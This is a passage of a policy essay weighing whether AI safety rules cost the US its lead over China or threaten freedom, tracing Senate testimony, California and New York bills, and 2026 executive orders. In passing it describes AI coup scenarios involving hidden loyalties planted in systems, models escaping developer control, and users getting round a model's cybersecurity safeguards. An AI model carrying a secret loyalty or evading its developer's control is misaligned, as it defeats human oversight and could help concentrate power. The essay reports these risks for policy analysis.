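Senator Ted Cruz of Texas made the fullest official statement of the objection on 8 May 2025. The Senate Commerce Committee, which he chairs, was questioning Altman, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the computing company CoreWeave and Brad Smith of Microsoft. According to the committee's official record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Cruz said the country could not lead in AI if it let regulation, "even the supposedly benign kind", hold back the invention or use of the technology. He included official "guidance documents" in this, and also raised the fear of state control by saying the phrase sounded like something out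 of Orwell.

Cruz cited Europe as evidence. He said the American and European economies were almost the same size in 1993 and the American one is now more than 50% larger, which he credited to America's light regulation of the internet. But he also said that technology and shale energy together explained virtually all of the difference, and internet rules had nothing to do with shale. His other figure, that European firms get only 6% of the world's funding for AI start-ups, is more relevant, but it doesn't separate the effect of regulation from that of Europe's smaller venture capital industry.

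Altman gave a more direct example, saying that "not available in the EU" had become something of an in-joke at OpenAI because Europe has a long process before a model can be released. This shows that rules can delay customers' access to a model, but not that they make OpenAI finish its next one any later, although a similar delay in its home market would presumably hurt its revenue more.

Cruz then asked how harmful it would be for America to adopt a "heavy handed prior approval" process. Altman said it would be "disastrous", Su agreed, and Smith warned against preapproval at state level too. Cruz had just cited California's SB 1047, the broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, but it did not require official permission to release a model. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, replied that he didn't think anyone on his side was proposing European-style preapproval, and asked Altman whether self-regulation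 was sufficient. Altman said "No". He thought some policy was good, though it could easily go too far. Altman's "disastrous" comment was about prior approval, so it is weak evidence against a disclosure law like SB 53.

The witnesses agreed that the lead was narrow. Altman thought American models were the best in the world, but said they were ahead by "not a huge amount of time", and Smith expected the race to remain close. Su said China was catching up because developers can get a lot done without the best chips. Cruz asked about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model had alarmed investors that January. Altman called it "not a huge deal". Intrator thought DeepSeek had made the public realise that China was a serious competitor.

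Much of what the witnesses wanted had little to do with safety rules. When Senator Tim Sheehy asked what the government should do to win the race, Smith's first answer was "more electricians". He later said that Microsoft's biggest permitting obstacle for data centres in America was a federal wetlands permit, which often took 18 to 24 months, compared with a typical six to nine months for state and local permits. Cruz ended by asking whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" without comprehensive state AI rules, or some other form of pre-emption. All four favoured a single federal approach, though Altman said he wasn't sure what a learning period meant.

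### How Altman changed his mind, twice

In 2023 Altman had asked Congress for a new federal agency to license and audit powerful models, as Fortune (2025) recalled after the hearing. In the Washington Post in July 2024, he wrote that the future of AI would be either democratic or authoritarian, with no third option. By May 2025 he was arguing against the kind of approval he had once proposed, which Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called "a notable shift in posture". In his written testimony, Altman asked for steps to ensure that "an American-led version of AI" would prevail over an authoritarian one.

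By September 2026 he had changed his position again, saying that safety measures have significant costs, that AI progress should be slower than it could be, and that pacing would be "well worth this cost". He added that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI had published a call for mandatory national safety requirements. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, listed measures including common tests, independent assessment and clear rules for reporting incidents.

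Lehane's list does not include a licence, so Altman may still think prior approval would be disastrous. But he now accepts that a rule can be right even if it slows American developers. OpenAI has also said it will advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, which makes little sense if no agreement with China is possible. Altman's reversals make it misleading to quote his 2025 testimony as his settled view, though they do not show which of his positions was correct.

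### What counts as winning

The speakers describe more than one kind of race. When Cruz asked who was ahead, Altman compared models, and by that measure the country with the most capable model wins. Schmidt cares more about how fast a country puts the technology to use. Sebastian Mallaby similarly suggests on another CFR podcast that the race may depend less on who builds the smartest model than on which country uses AI across its economy.

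For Smith, the deciding factor is "whose technology is most broadly adopted in the rest of the world", where 78% of people live. He pointed to Huawei, the Chinese company that sold telecommunications equipment across the developing world and then proved hard to displace. Vance told Beck that AI dominance was critical for military defence. Cruz said after the hearing that the winner "will dominate the coming decades, both economically and militarily" (*China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*). Trump treated the prize as something a country reaches first when he vowed at the United Nations in September 2026 that the United States would win superintelligence (Revell, 2026, *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech*).

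Whether a policy seems likely to lose the race can depend on what "winning" means. Biden's "diffusion rule" would have capped the number of advanced AI chips that many countries could buy. Smith said it sent 120 nations the message that they could not count on America for AI, and all four witnesses were glad that Trump was rescinding it. If winning means global market share, the caps would have helped China. If it means having the best model, or reaching superintelligence first, the caps might have helped America by keeping chips out of places from which smugglers could send them to China. Similarly, a safety rule that requires a long test before public release could lose a company foreign customers, but it need not stop the American armed forces from using the model in the meantime.

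Senator Andy Kim pressed the witnesses to define the race. Altman told him that foreign use of American infrastructure and of American applications were "heavily interrelated". Su described a cycle in which wider adoption attracts more developers, who improve the technology and so increase the lead. This is plausible, and it means a loss on one measure could spread to others.

Even so, objectors who say the lead is small usually mean the months between the best American and Chinese models, while those who say second place would be disastrous usually mean military domination or superintelligence. An argument that combines the two premises needs the further claim that a few months' advantage in models turns into lasting power. Caplan's doubts about world conquest through an AI breakthrough count against that claim. Smith's version doesn't need it, since a country can lose markets gradually,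 but lost exports are a much smaller harm than the ones the strictest safety rules are meant to prevent.

### Anthropic's version of the argument

Anthropic accepts much of the case about China but draws a different policy from it. Its paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that democracies must lead in AI because whoever builds the most advanced systems will shape the rules for using them. The company mainly fears that powerful AI could replace the people authoritarian governments have always relied on for surveillance and repression. It also fears that AI could give these governments a military advantage. It cites Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected partners in April 2026, which can find software vulnerabilities and link them into attacks. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to get further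 into American infrastructure.

The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, which gives democracies time to set rules. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster and selling it cheaply abroad. Anthropic thinks the outcome depends mostly on compute, so it puts tighter export controls first, with more enforcement against smuggling and against Chinese use of restricted chips in foreign data centres. It also wants the government to promote exports of American AI and to deter distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs to copy its abilities.

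Anthropic is wary of the word "race" because it suggests a finish line where one side wins for good. It prefers to describe a continuing contest on four fronts: the capability of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and each country's political stability as AI changes the economy. It considers capability the most important, but says a country with slightly weaker models could come out ahead by using them better.

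In the paper, Anthropic also argues that a lead makes safety rules possible, whereas the common objection is that safety rules use up the lead. When rivals are level, companies on both sides feel pressure to release models before taking prudent precautions, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. In the sum above, a larger L leaves room for a larger D. The company also believes that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is well ahead.

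The argument is serious, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in it, since tighter controls on chips and distillation would weaken its Chinese competitors. The plan also has a gap, because none of the three policies it recommends is a safety rule for American developers. A government could follow all three, gain a two-year lead and then use none of it for safety. The claim about talks is also uncertain, because a country that is far behind may want an agreement that slows the leader but may also suspect that the agreement is meant to keep it behind. In his September essay, Amodei went further than the May paper by asking developers to slow down and governments to coordinate, including with China.

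### Accepting the race and still wanting rules

The sum also shows why someone can want to beat China and still support regulation. Such a person cares about the total effect of government policy on the lead. If, to use invented numbers, better enforcement of chip controls added three months to the lead and a testing rule took away one, the country would have both the rule and a larger lead. Khosla opposes aggressive regulation, but he wants strong export controls, easier immigration for skilled workers and much more spending on safety research.

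Some rules might also help on the measure Smith considers decisive. He told the committee in writing that other countries will use American AI only if they can trust it. When Senator Todd Young asked about international standards, Smith said the United States had never passed a national privacy law while Europe had passed two. As a result, he said, most sizeable American companies now follow European rules at home. "You cannot be in the game if you do nothing," he said. He wanted a light approach and worried about setting standards too early, but he did not think having no rules was the way to win.

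Schatz made a more basic point when he told the witnesses that "we need to understand what we are racing for". If the aim is to protect Americans and their political system, an American model that escapes its developer's control could defeat that aim even if China did nothing. Someone who fears both this and losing the race has to judge each rule by how much danger it removes and how much it shortens the American lead. That person could reject a year-long American pause because they accept all four premises of the case against it, but still support a duty to report dangerous incidents because it would cause almost no delay.

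## The case that safety rules protect freedom and the national lead

Many supporters of safety rules share the fears behind both objections but think that unregulated AI is the greater danger. Their argument about tyranny starts from the fact that rulers need other people to carry out their orders. A president who wants to fire on a crowd needs troops who will obey, and one who wants to jail critics needs police, prosecutors and clerks. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Its members got in anyway and voted within hours to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, it credited the quick vote partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively.

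*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence as AI takes over their work, describes two ways security forces restrain a government. They can refuse particular orders, and if the government badly harms the population they come from, they can overthrow it or let others do so. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would weaken both restraints. A state with good enough AI might also predict unrest and stop it before protesters could put pressure on officials.

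People who argue that safety rules lead to totalitarian control fear that AI would make a tyranny permanent, but their argument depends on a world authority being set up first. People who argue that the rules protect freedom fear the same outcome, but think one national government or even one company would be enough to bring it about.

### How a small group could take power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought analysed this danger in "AI-Enabled Coups" (April 2025). According to the summary in *the coup that arrived early*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, their report argues that advanced AI makes it easier to seize power in three ways. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI workers loyal only to him. A developer could give a system a secret loyalty that is hard to detect, and armed forces might then buy that system. A few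 people might also have exclusive access to the most capable models, so nobody else could match their planning or hacking.

The last of these is usually imagined happening inside an AI company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on models that developers use internally, describes a hypothetical executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to their company's next system and gradually turn it to their own purposes. They could do this without anyone outside the company ever using the model, so a rule that applied only at public release would come too late.

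Hadshar also thinks power could become extremely concentrated without a coup. In an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi introduces, she argues that checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speed, and that a group with a vast, fast AI workforce might get around them. Elections could continue but matter much less.

Nobody has yet taken power in this way. These scenarios require AI that can replace most of the people on whom a government depends, including those who carry weapons. Existing safety laws also leave a gap. California's SB 53, for example, might not count an executive's use of a perfectly obedient model to gain political power as a catastrophic risk. The law's whistleblower protections and reports on internal use could still help, but anyone who supports safety rules mainly to prevent a coup should want different rules from those that legislatures have passed so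 far.

### Amodei's limits on companies and the state

Amodei has proposed limits on how democracies use AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in a January 2026 essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", he wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me" and, after discussing governments, named AI companies as "the next tier of risk". He thought democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic enemies, and he ruled out domestic mass surveillance and propaganda. He pointed out that the American government could probably record every conversation in a public place without violating the Constitution. Until now nobody could have listened to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out how loyal most citizens were.

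In June, Amodei followed his earlier warnings with a policy proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. It compares frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify as safe. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release, but only because of those dangers. The proposal comes close to licensing, whereas in 2025 Anthropic had asked only for transparency because, Amodei writes, the risks were then too unclear for lawmakers to target them well.

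In the same essay, Amodei also proposes limits on the state. He wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons in domestic law enforcement, and wants courts and legislatures to oversee military ones, perhaps through an off switch held by judges. He would stop agencies from buying data that Americans have given to private companies and analyzing it in bulk. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action would have a right to AI advice at least as good as the government's. Hadshar similarly suggests giving legislators, judges and investigative journalists access to frontier AI so that the executive branch is not alone in having it.

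The main weakness of this position is that a state strong enough to restrain AI companies can abuse that strength. Amodei asks for safeguards against political favouritism but does not describe them. His own company, Anthropic, has faced this problem. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) recounts that the Defense Department named Anthropic a supply chain risk in 2026, a label ordinarily reserved for foreign adversaries, and that Anthropic sued. This happened without any licensing law, so refusing to pass one would not keep AI companies safe from the state. But the dispute is a reason to give the power to block models to a body that a president can't easily direct.

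Companies can also strengthen a government they say they want to limit. The Decoder, a news site, notes that Anthropic's model Claude runs on classified networks through partners such as Palantir, whose software American immigration authorities use to track migrants. This doesn't breach Amodei's stated limits, but the site worries that Anthropic's products could still help autocracy at home.

### Acting before a disaster

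Another argument for modest rules is that the alternative may be severe rules written in a panic. About six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which greatly widened the government's surveillance powers. Only one senator voted against it. If terrorists used AI to kill thousands of people, legislators would probably act just as fast. Amodei warned in January that an overreaction to AI-driven terrorism could lead to an autocratic surveillance state. Bostrom argues for starting carefully in calm times because he has the same fear.

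Early rules might prevent a disaster. If they failed, the government would still have test results, incident reports and officials who understood the technology, so legislators could restrict what had gone wrong instead of everything related to it. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimates that the burden of disclosure or testing rules would be small. By this argument, someone who fears a worldwide halt to AI development or the policing of home computers has a reason to support SB 53.

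The history doesn't fully support this. By 2001 the United States already had airport security checks and a law governing foreign intelligence surveillance, and Congress passed the PATRIOT Act anyway. Modest rules may also make severe ones easier, as in Volokh's example of a gun register. Which effect is larger depends on the rule. Incident reports would help officials aim a later law more precisely but would be little use for policing the public. A register of everyone who owned powerful chips would be useful for both.

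Rules written early can also miss the real danger. Amodei says Anthropic has seen this in its voluntary safety policy. He writes that when a list of requirements is rigid, the ones that hardly matter can easily take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. A statute is much harder to amend than a company's policy. If a badly aimed law failed to prevent a disaster, the public might conclude that only something harsher would work.

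### Rules that stop theft

Some safety rules could lengthen the American lead by making AI models harder to steal. A model's weights are a file, and anyone who copies it gets the result of an expensive training run without repeating it. Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023 and developers soon built many other models from them. A breach at OpenAI the same year exposed details of its internal work.

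SB 53 makes large developers explain how they protect unreleased weights but sets no standard for them to meet. Amodei would require strong security, regular exercises in which testers try to break in, and cooperation with the government against the most capable attackers. As a hypothetical example, if such a rule delayed American developers by two weeks but prevented a theft that would have wiped out a six-month lead, the country would keep a lead of five and a half months instead of losing it all. A company might not choose this level of protection itself, because it would pay the full cost while the rest of the country shared the benefit.

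Securing a model's weights does not stop Chinese developers from learning from published research, hiring experienced staff or distilling the model through its public service. Protecting the lead also conflicts somewhat with preventing a coup. Letting fewer people reach the best model makes it harder to steal, but brings the company closer to the exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors fear. Outside auditors and several separate insiders with the power to object would reduce that problem, though each is another person a spy could recruit.

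### Buterin's alternative to central control

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, fears both uncontrolled AI and the authority that might be set up to control it. In "My techno-optimism", an essay he published in November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto, he agreed that technology has done enormous good but argued that some of it deserves more encouragement than the rest. He wants people to speed up inventions that favour defenders over attackers, and calls the idea "d/acc", in which the d can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential.

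Defensive technology includes vaccines, air filtration that removes viruses, and software that can be mathematically proven secure. Buterin also includes tools against misinformation, such as the notes that users of the social network X attach to misleading posts. A note appears only when people who usually disagree both find it helpful. These technologies all protect people without giving anyone the power to decide who is dangerous. Filtered air, for example, protects the people in a building from an engineered virus whether or not the police have identified the person who made it.

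Buterin is nonetheless willing to slow AI down. In a series of online polls he ran, most respondents would rather delay highly advanced AI by a decade than let a single company, government or international body monopolise it. His followers are not a representative sample, but he shares their preference for avoiding a monopoly. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he suggested starting with legal liability for harm. If that were not enough, he would consider a "soft pause" that cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

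He designed the mechanism to be hard to abuse. Industrial AI hardware would stop working unless it received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would not name any device, so the bodies could approve all of the hardware or none of it. They couldn't switch off the computers of a dissident or a rival company while leaving a friend's running.

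Someone who accepts Thiel's warning about protectors who promise safety could support most of this programme, since filters and vaccines don't need a world ruler. The programme's main difficulty is that defence may not keep up with attack. Amodei notes that attackers have a strong advantage in biology, and a population can take years to install filters, while an attacker needs to beat them only once. The soft pause would give defenders more time, but it would also bring back some central authority, because somebody has to make manufacturers everywhere install the mechanism.

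### Who benefits from talk of a race

Some critics think the China objection is wrong to describe AI as a race. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argued in 2023 that industry and national security figures were using the idea of a race to fend off regulation and win public money. When Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook testified to Congress in 2018, a photographer captured his notes, which included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 twelve former senior defence officials claimed in a letter that antitrust bills would endanger national security. Politico found that all of them had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies. Meanwhile, China was fining its own technology giants, Alibaba and Tencent.

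These examples concern competition law, not safety rules, but they show that before anyone proposed a law like SB 53, companies were already citing China to avoid regulations that had little in common. The objection should therefore carry less weight when a company makes it without showing how the particular rule would cause a delay.

Talk of a race may also be dangerous. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that both such talk and a real race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They wanted researchers to describe AI in ways that encourage cooperation. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, similarly argued to a more hawkish audience that falling behind was less of a danger to each country than the belief in a race, which would push everyone to deploy unsafe systems.

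Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, returned to the subject in May 2025 with "The Most Dangerous Fiction", which compares what Americans say about the race with what China is doing. He describes China's 2023 rules on generative AI as "quite heavy-handed", according to Abiri, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of an unrestrained rival.

People can exaggerate a real rivalry. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, but the United States turned out to be well ahead. The Soviet Union was still a dangerous opponent, and by the early 1970s it had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged in 2018 that the talk of an AI race reflected real changes in strategy, including China's stated goal of leading the world in AI.

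Amodei thinks a country three years behind in powerful AI could be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips among its members, denies them to adversaries and coordinates safety rules. He sees the race with China as a reason to make the rules international, so that allies' companies face the same burden.

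### The "regulation sacrifice"

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that countries are competing, and asks whether deregulation would make them more secure. He criticizes what he calls the "regulation sacrifice", the belief that a state should give up safety oversight now to win the competition, and make rules afterwards. He argues that this belief depends on three false assumptions.

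Abiri argues that a burst of unregulated speed cannot produce a durable lead, because rivals catch up within months as costs fall, researchers publish their work and staff change employers. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to win first and regulate later, but a poor one to Cruz's witnesses, who opposed prior approval partly because the lead was already small. They could accept every figure and still conclude that America has no time to spare.

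Abiri calls another assumption "low drag", a confusing name for the belief that rules slow developers enough to matter. He counters with two examples. Britain's financial regulator let firms test new products under supervision and cut the average time to authorise them by 40%, and the median American review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. These cases show that a well-funded regulator with deadlines can become faster, but not that firms would have been slower without a regulator. Abiri concedes that bad rules can be costly, citing an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, cost American banks over $50 billion a year, but none of his figures measure the effect of an AI safety rule.

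The remaining assumption is that a country gains more security by reaching the frontier first than it loses by governing AI development lightly. Abiri expects cyberattacks and machine-made disinformation in the near term, then biological weapons within reach of small groups, and eventually AI that nobody controls. He argues that deregulation makes each threat worse because companies release dangerous capabilities sooner and adversaries soon have them too. If every country deregulates to get ahead, they all become less safe, which he calls "mutually assured deregulation".

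This is the most important part of his case, since it challenges the idea that speed and security go together. But it is a stronger argument for rules in several countries than for rules in one. If a Chinese developer published the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, California could not recall them, however carefully it had regulated Anthropic. American rules would still reduce the danger from American models, which matters most while American models are the most capable. They would also allow time to prepare defences before a less careful developer caught up.

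## How the two objections have been used against particular proposals

### SB 1047 in California

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, was the first big test of the two objections. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage. The state's Attorney General could have sued, but no official would have approved models in advance.

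People who fear government control could object to specific provisions of the bill. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer who used enough compute to train a covered model. An early draft would also have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and required developers to certify their compliance to it under penalty of perjury. Wiener dropped the agency and the perjury clause in August 2024 but kept the duty to identify customers.

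Opponents mostly talked about California's economy and open-weight models, and much less about tyranny or China. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in Fortune that the bill would hurt universities and small developers who build on other people's models. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Jason Kwon of OpenAI came closest to the China objection when he called, in a letter to Wiener, for federal rules instead of state ones to protect "America's AI edge".

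Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it selected models by their size and cost, so it would cover a large model used for harmless work but not a small one used for dangerous work. In his veto message he praised the state's AI industry but didn't mention China. He then asked a group of experts to study the question, including Li, who had opposed this particular bill but not safety rules in general. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, and Wiener drew on it for SB 53.

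### Federal attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Cruz had asked his witnesses about such a "learning period" two weeks earlier. This time the China objection was used to support a proposal. The ban's supporters said that American developers could not stay ahead of China while obeying fifty sets of state rules. But the ban would have covered much more than safety rules, including state laws on hiring software, faked videos and chatbots for children.

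The ban failed because it was so broad. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to oppose it, as did 17 Republican governors, who wanted to keep their power to protect their own citizens. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the House bill, said afterwards that the clause violated states' rights and that she would have voted no had she known about it. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a state that protects musicians from AI copies of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for artists and children, then abandoned it because she thought the exceptions were too weak.

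On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The margin was larger than the actual opposition, because senators who liked the idea, including Cruz, voted to remove it once it had clearly lost. Still, the China objection did not outweigh concerns about states' rights and children's safety, even though the ban's supporters raised it in a Congress their own party controlled.

Trump made the argument himself that November, writing that without a single federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race". Republican leaders tried to put pre-emption into the annual defence bill and failed again, so on 11 December he signed the executive order on state laws. In it he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws, and he threatened to withhold some broadband money. An executive order cannot cancel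 a state law by itself, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Most critics of SB 53 objected to a state making the rules. In August 2025 OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote to Newsom asking California to accept compliance with federal or European standards instead. He asked Newsom to imagine how the space race would have gone if state rules had held back California's aerospace companies. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it in September. In October Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that companies bend regulation to their own advantage, for example by getting rules that they can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't.

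The China objection was more prominent in New York. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors, said in November 2025 that laws like the RAISE Act would slow American progress and open the door for China to win. Hochul still signed the act in December, about a week after Trump's order on state laws. She first negotiated changes, which included removing a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm. Industry lobbying therefore weakened the act considerably but did not stop it. It is hard to say how much the China objection contributed, since companies also wanted New York's rules to match California's to avoid the cost of complying with two different sets.

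### The testing order that Trump postponed and then signed

The China objection had its clearest success in May 2026, against a proposal that would not have bound any company. According to *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve head Jerome Powell called in the chief executives of large banks in April to warn them about the cybersecurity risks of Anthropic's Mythos model. The administration then drafted an executive order on AI and cybersecurity.

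Most of the draft dealt with the government's own defences. One section invited developers to give officials access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before release. The drafters also wrote that nothing in the section authorised mandatory licensing. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, describe the section as about the mildest serious response a government could make. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the voluntary reviews, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). Days earlier, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had urged him to make testing compulsory.

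On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the heads of the main AI companies to the signing of an AI order the next afternoon. That night Sacks, who had left his job as Trump's AI adviser in March, began telling people he worried that the voluntary reviews could become mandatory, as Pigman (2026) reports in *Who killed Trump's AI order?* Officials had believed he supported the order. He called Trump on Thursday morning and reportedly warned that it would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air.

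Trump delayed an executive order on cyber threats that he thought "could have been a blocker", according to Mitchell (2026), in *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*. He told reporters that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

His remark came hours after Sacks's call and repeated its argument, which suggests that the China objection mattered. But there are other explanations. A source told Axios that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). People in the industry also questioned why the Treasury would lead on software security, which other agencies normally handle. Some of the people who spoke to Nextgov said that several chief executives couldn't attend (*White House postpones signing of AI executive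 order*, 2026). Reports also conflict about who lobbied the president. Axios and the Washington Post named Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta along with Sacks, but Musk and Meta both said that the conversations with Trump took place only after he had decided.

Trump signed the order on 2 June, twelve days after postponing it. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the final text "nearly identical" to the leaked draft, but the review period did change. The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a review of up to 30 days before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners. Companies had reportedly pushed for 14 days. The objection, along with any other factors, therefore delayed the order by less than two weeks and may have shortened the reviews.

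The shorter period addresses a real concern. Frazier and Rozenshtein acknowledge that a laboratory that takes part in a 90-day review releases its model later than one that doesn't. They cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who noted that companies had released six models in a recent three-month period. If the American lead were six months and a review stopped all development for its full length, a 90-day review would use up about half the lead and a 30-day review about a sixth. That is the worst case, since a developer can keep training its next model while officials examine the last one.

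Sacks also worried about control. On his podcast that month he said "AI ideologues or doomers" were using Mythos to "create a permanent new infrastructure in Washington". The disclaimer about licensing can't fully resolve this worry, because a later president could replace the order with a stricter one. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that a voluntary scheme can become a model for a compulsory one, and that officials who help choose which companies get a model early can favour some over others. But they think having no settled procedure is worse, because officials then get access through private channels on unwritten terms.

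Events later in June supported them. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the administration banned two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get round their cybersecurity safeguards. The administration used export control law, since no federal law dealt with AI safety. It therefore kept two American models off the market without a licensing law, in the same month that it had ruled out licensing in writing.

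An official confirmed to CBS News that the administration had finished its voluntary testing framework in early August, but gave no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). Officials also circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory organisation, through which companies would police their own industry, but that plan stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

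### The reaction to the pacing proposal

Amodei's pacing proposal of 12 September 2026 was much more demanding than a voluntary review. He warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported a slowdown, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated that he agreed.

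Sacks replied the next day that if the unreleased models were frightening enough, he supported the companies' decision to be responsible, but they should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law so they could form a cartel. He also thought their motives were partly commercial, since a company whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack could face enormous claims for compensation. *Hey Dario* (2026), a Washington Free Beacon editorial that quotes Sacks's post at length, adds the China objection, arguing that global pacing would mean "ceding the American edge in AI development".

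Sacks is right that Anthropic doesn't need permission to slow down alone. But Amodei argued that one company's restraint would not be enough, because the others would carry on. Sacks reasons the same way about countries when he warns that American rules would help China. If one country's restraint is pointless unless its rival joins in, the same is probably true of companies, and someone has to be able to impose restraint on all of them.

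Trump made his best-known comment on 14 September, when he phoned Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was speaking at a conference in Los Angeles. Huang took the call in front of the audience. "It's a hoax," Trump said of the danger. "The robots are not going to be taking over the world." He used the same word on social media, and also called the warnings a "sick conspiracy". Huang had already dismissed the risks as overblown. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI developers slowed down, and in November 2025 Huang had told the Financial Times that China was going to win the AI race, partly because of American state rules. ABC News reports that Zuckerberg also opposed a coordinated slowdown.

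Trump also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". This contradicts Sacks, who thinks they want regulation because it would protect them from newer rivals. The rules can't both ruin the large companies and entrench them, though either claim would be a reason for suspicion. In the post where he rejected guardrails, Trump also wrote that his government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", and he singled out Amodei. That statement gives people who fear state control of AI at least as much reason to worry as a published safety plan does.

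House Speaker Mike Johnson put the China objection most carefully. He told reporters on 15 September that companies could regulate themselves and should slow down if they wanted to, but that Congress could not impose a moratorium "because then we will lose our edge to China" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). His argument doesn't apply to the bills with the most support in Congress, because none of them contains a moratorium.

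### The United Nations speech and the weeks after it

On 22 September, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, opened the General Assembly by calling for "the responsible pacing of AI" and extra safeguards. According to Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, he relied on a new report in which a UN scientific panel warned of a slight but real chance of catastrophic and irreversible harm. Trump gave his "globalist scheme" speech less than an hour later.

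Trump was raising the control objection, unusually against international oversight. He said little about how oversight would turn into domination and put more effort into discrediting the people who asked for it, saying they were the same ones who had predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. In *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, Kovac (2026) points out that Trump's account of climate science was false. Even an accurate account would have had limited force, since a mistaken climate forecast is not evidence about whether an AI system can escape its developer. Trump also said of AI in the speech that "we have to be careful".

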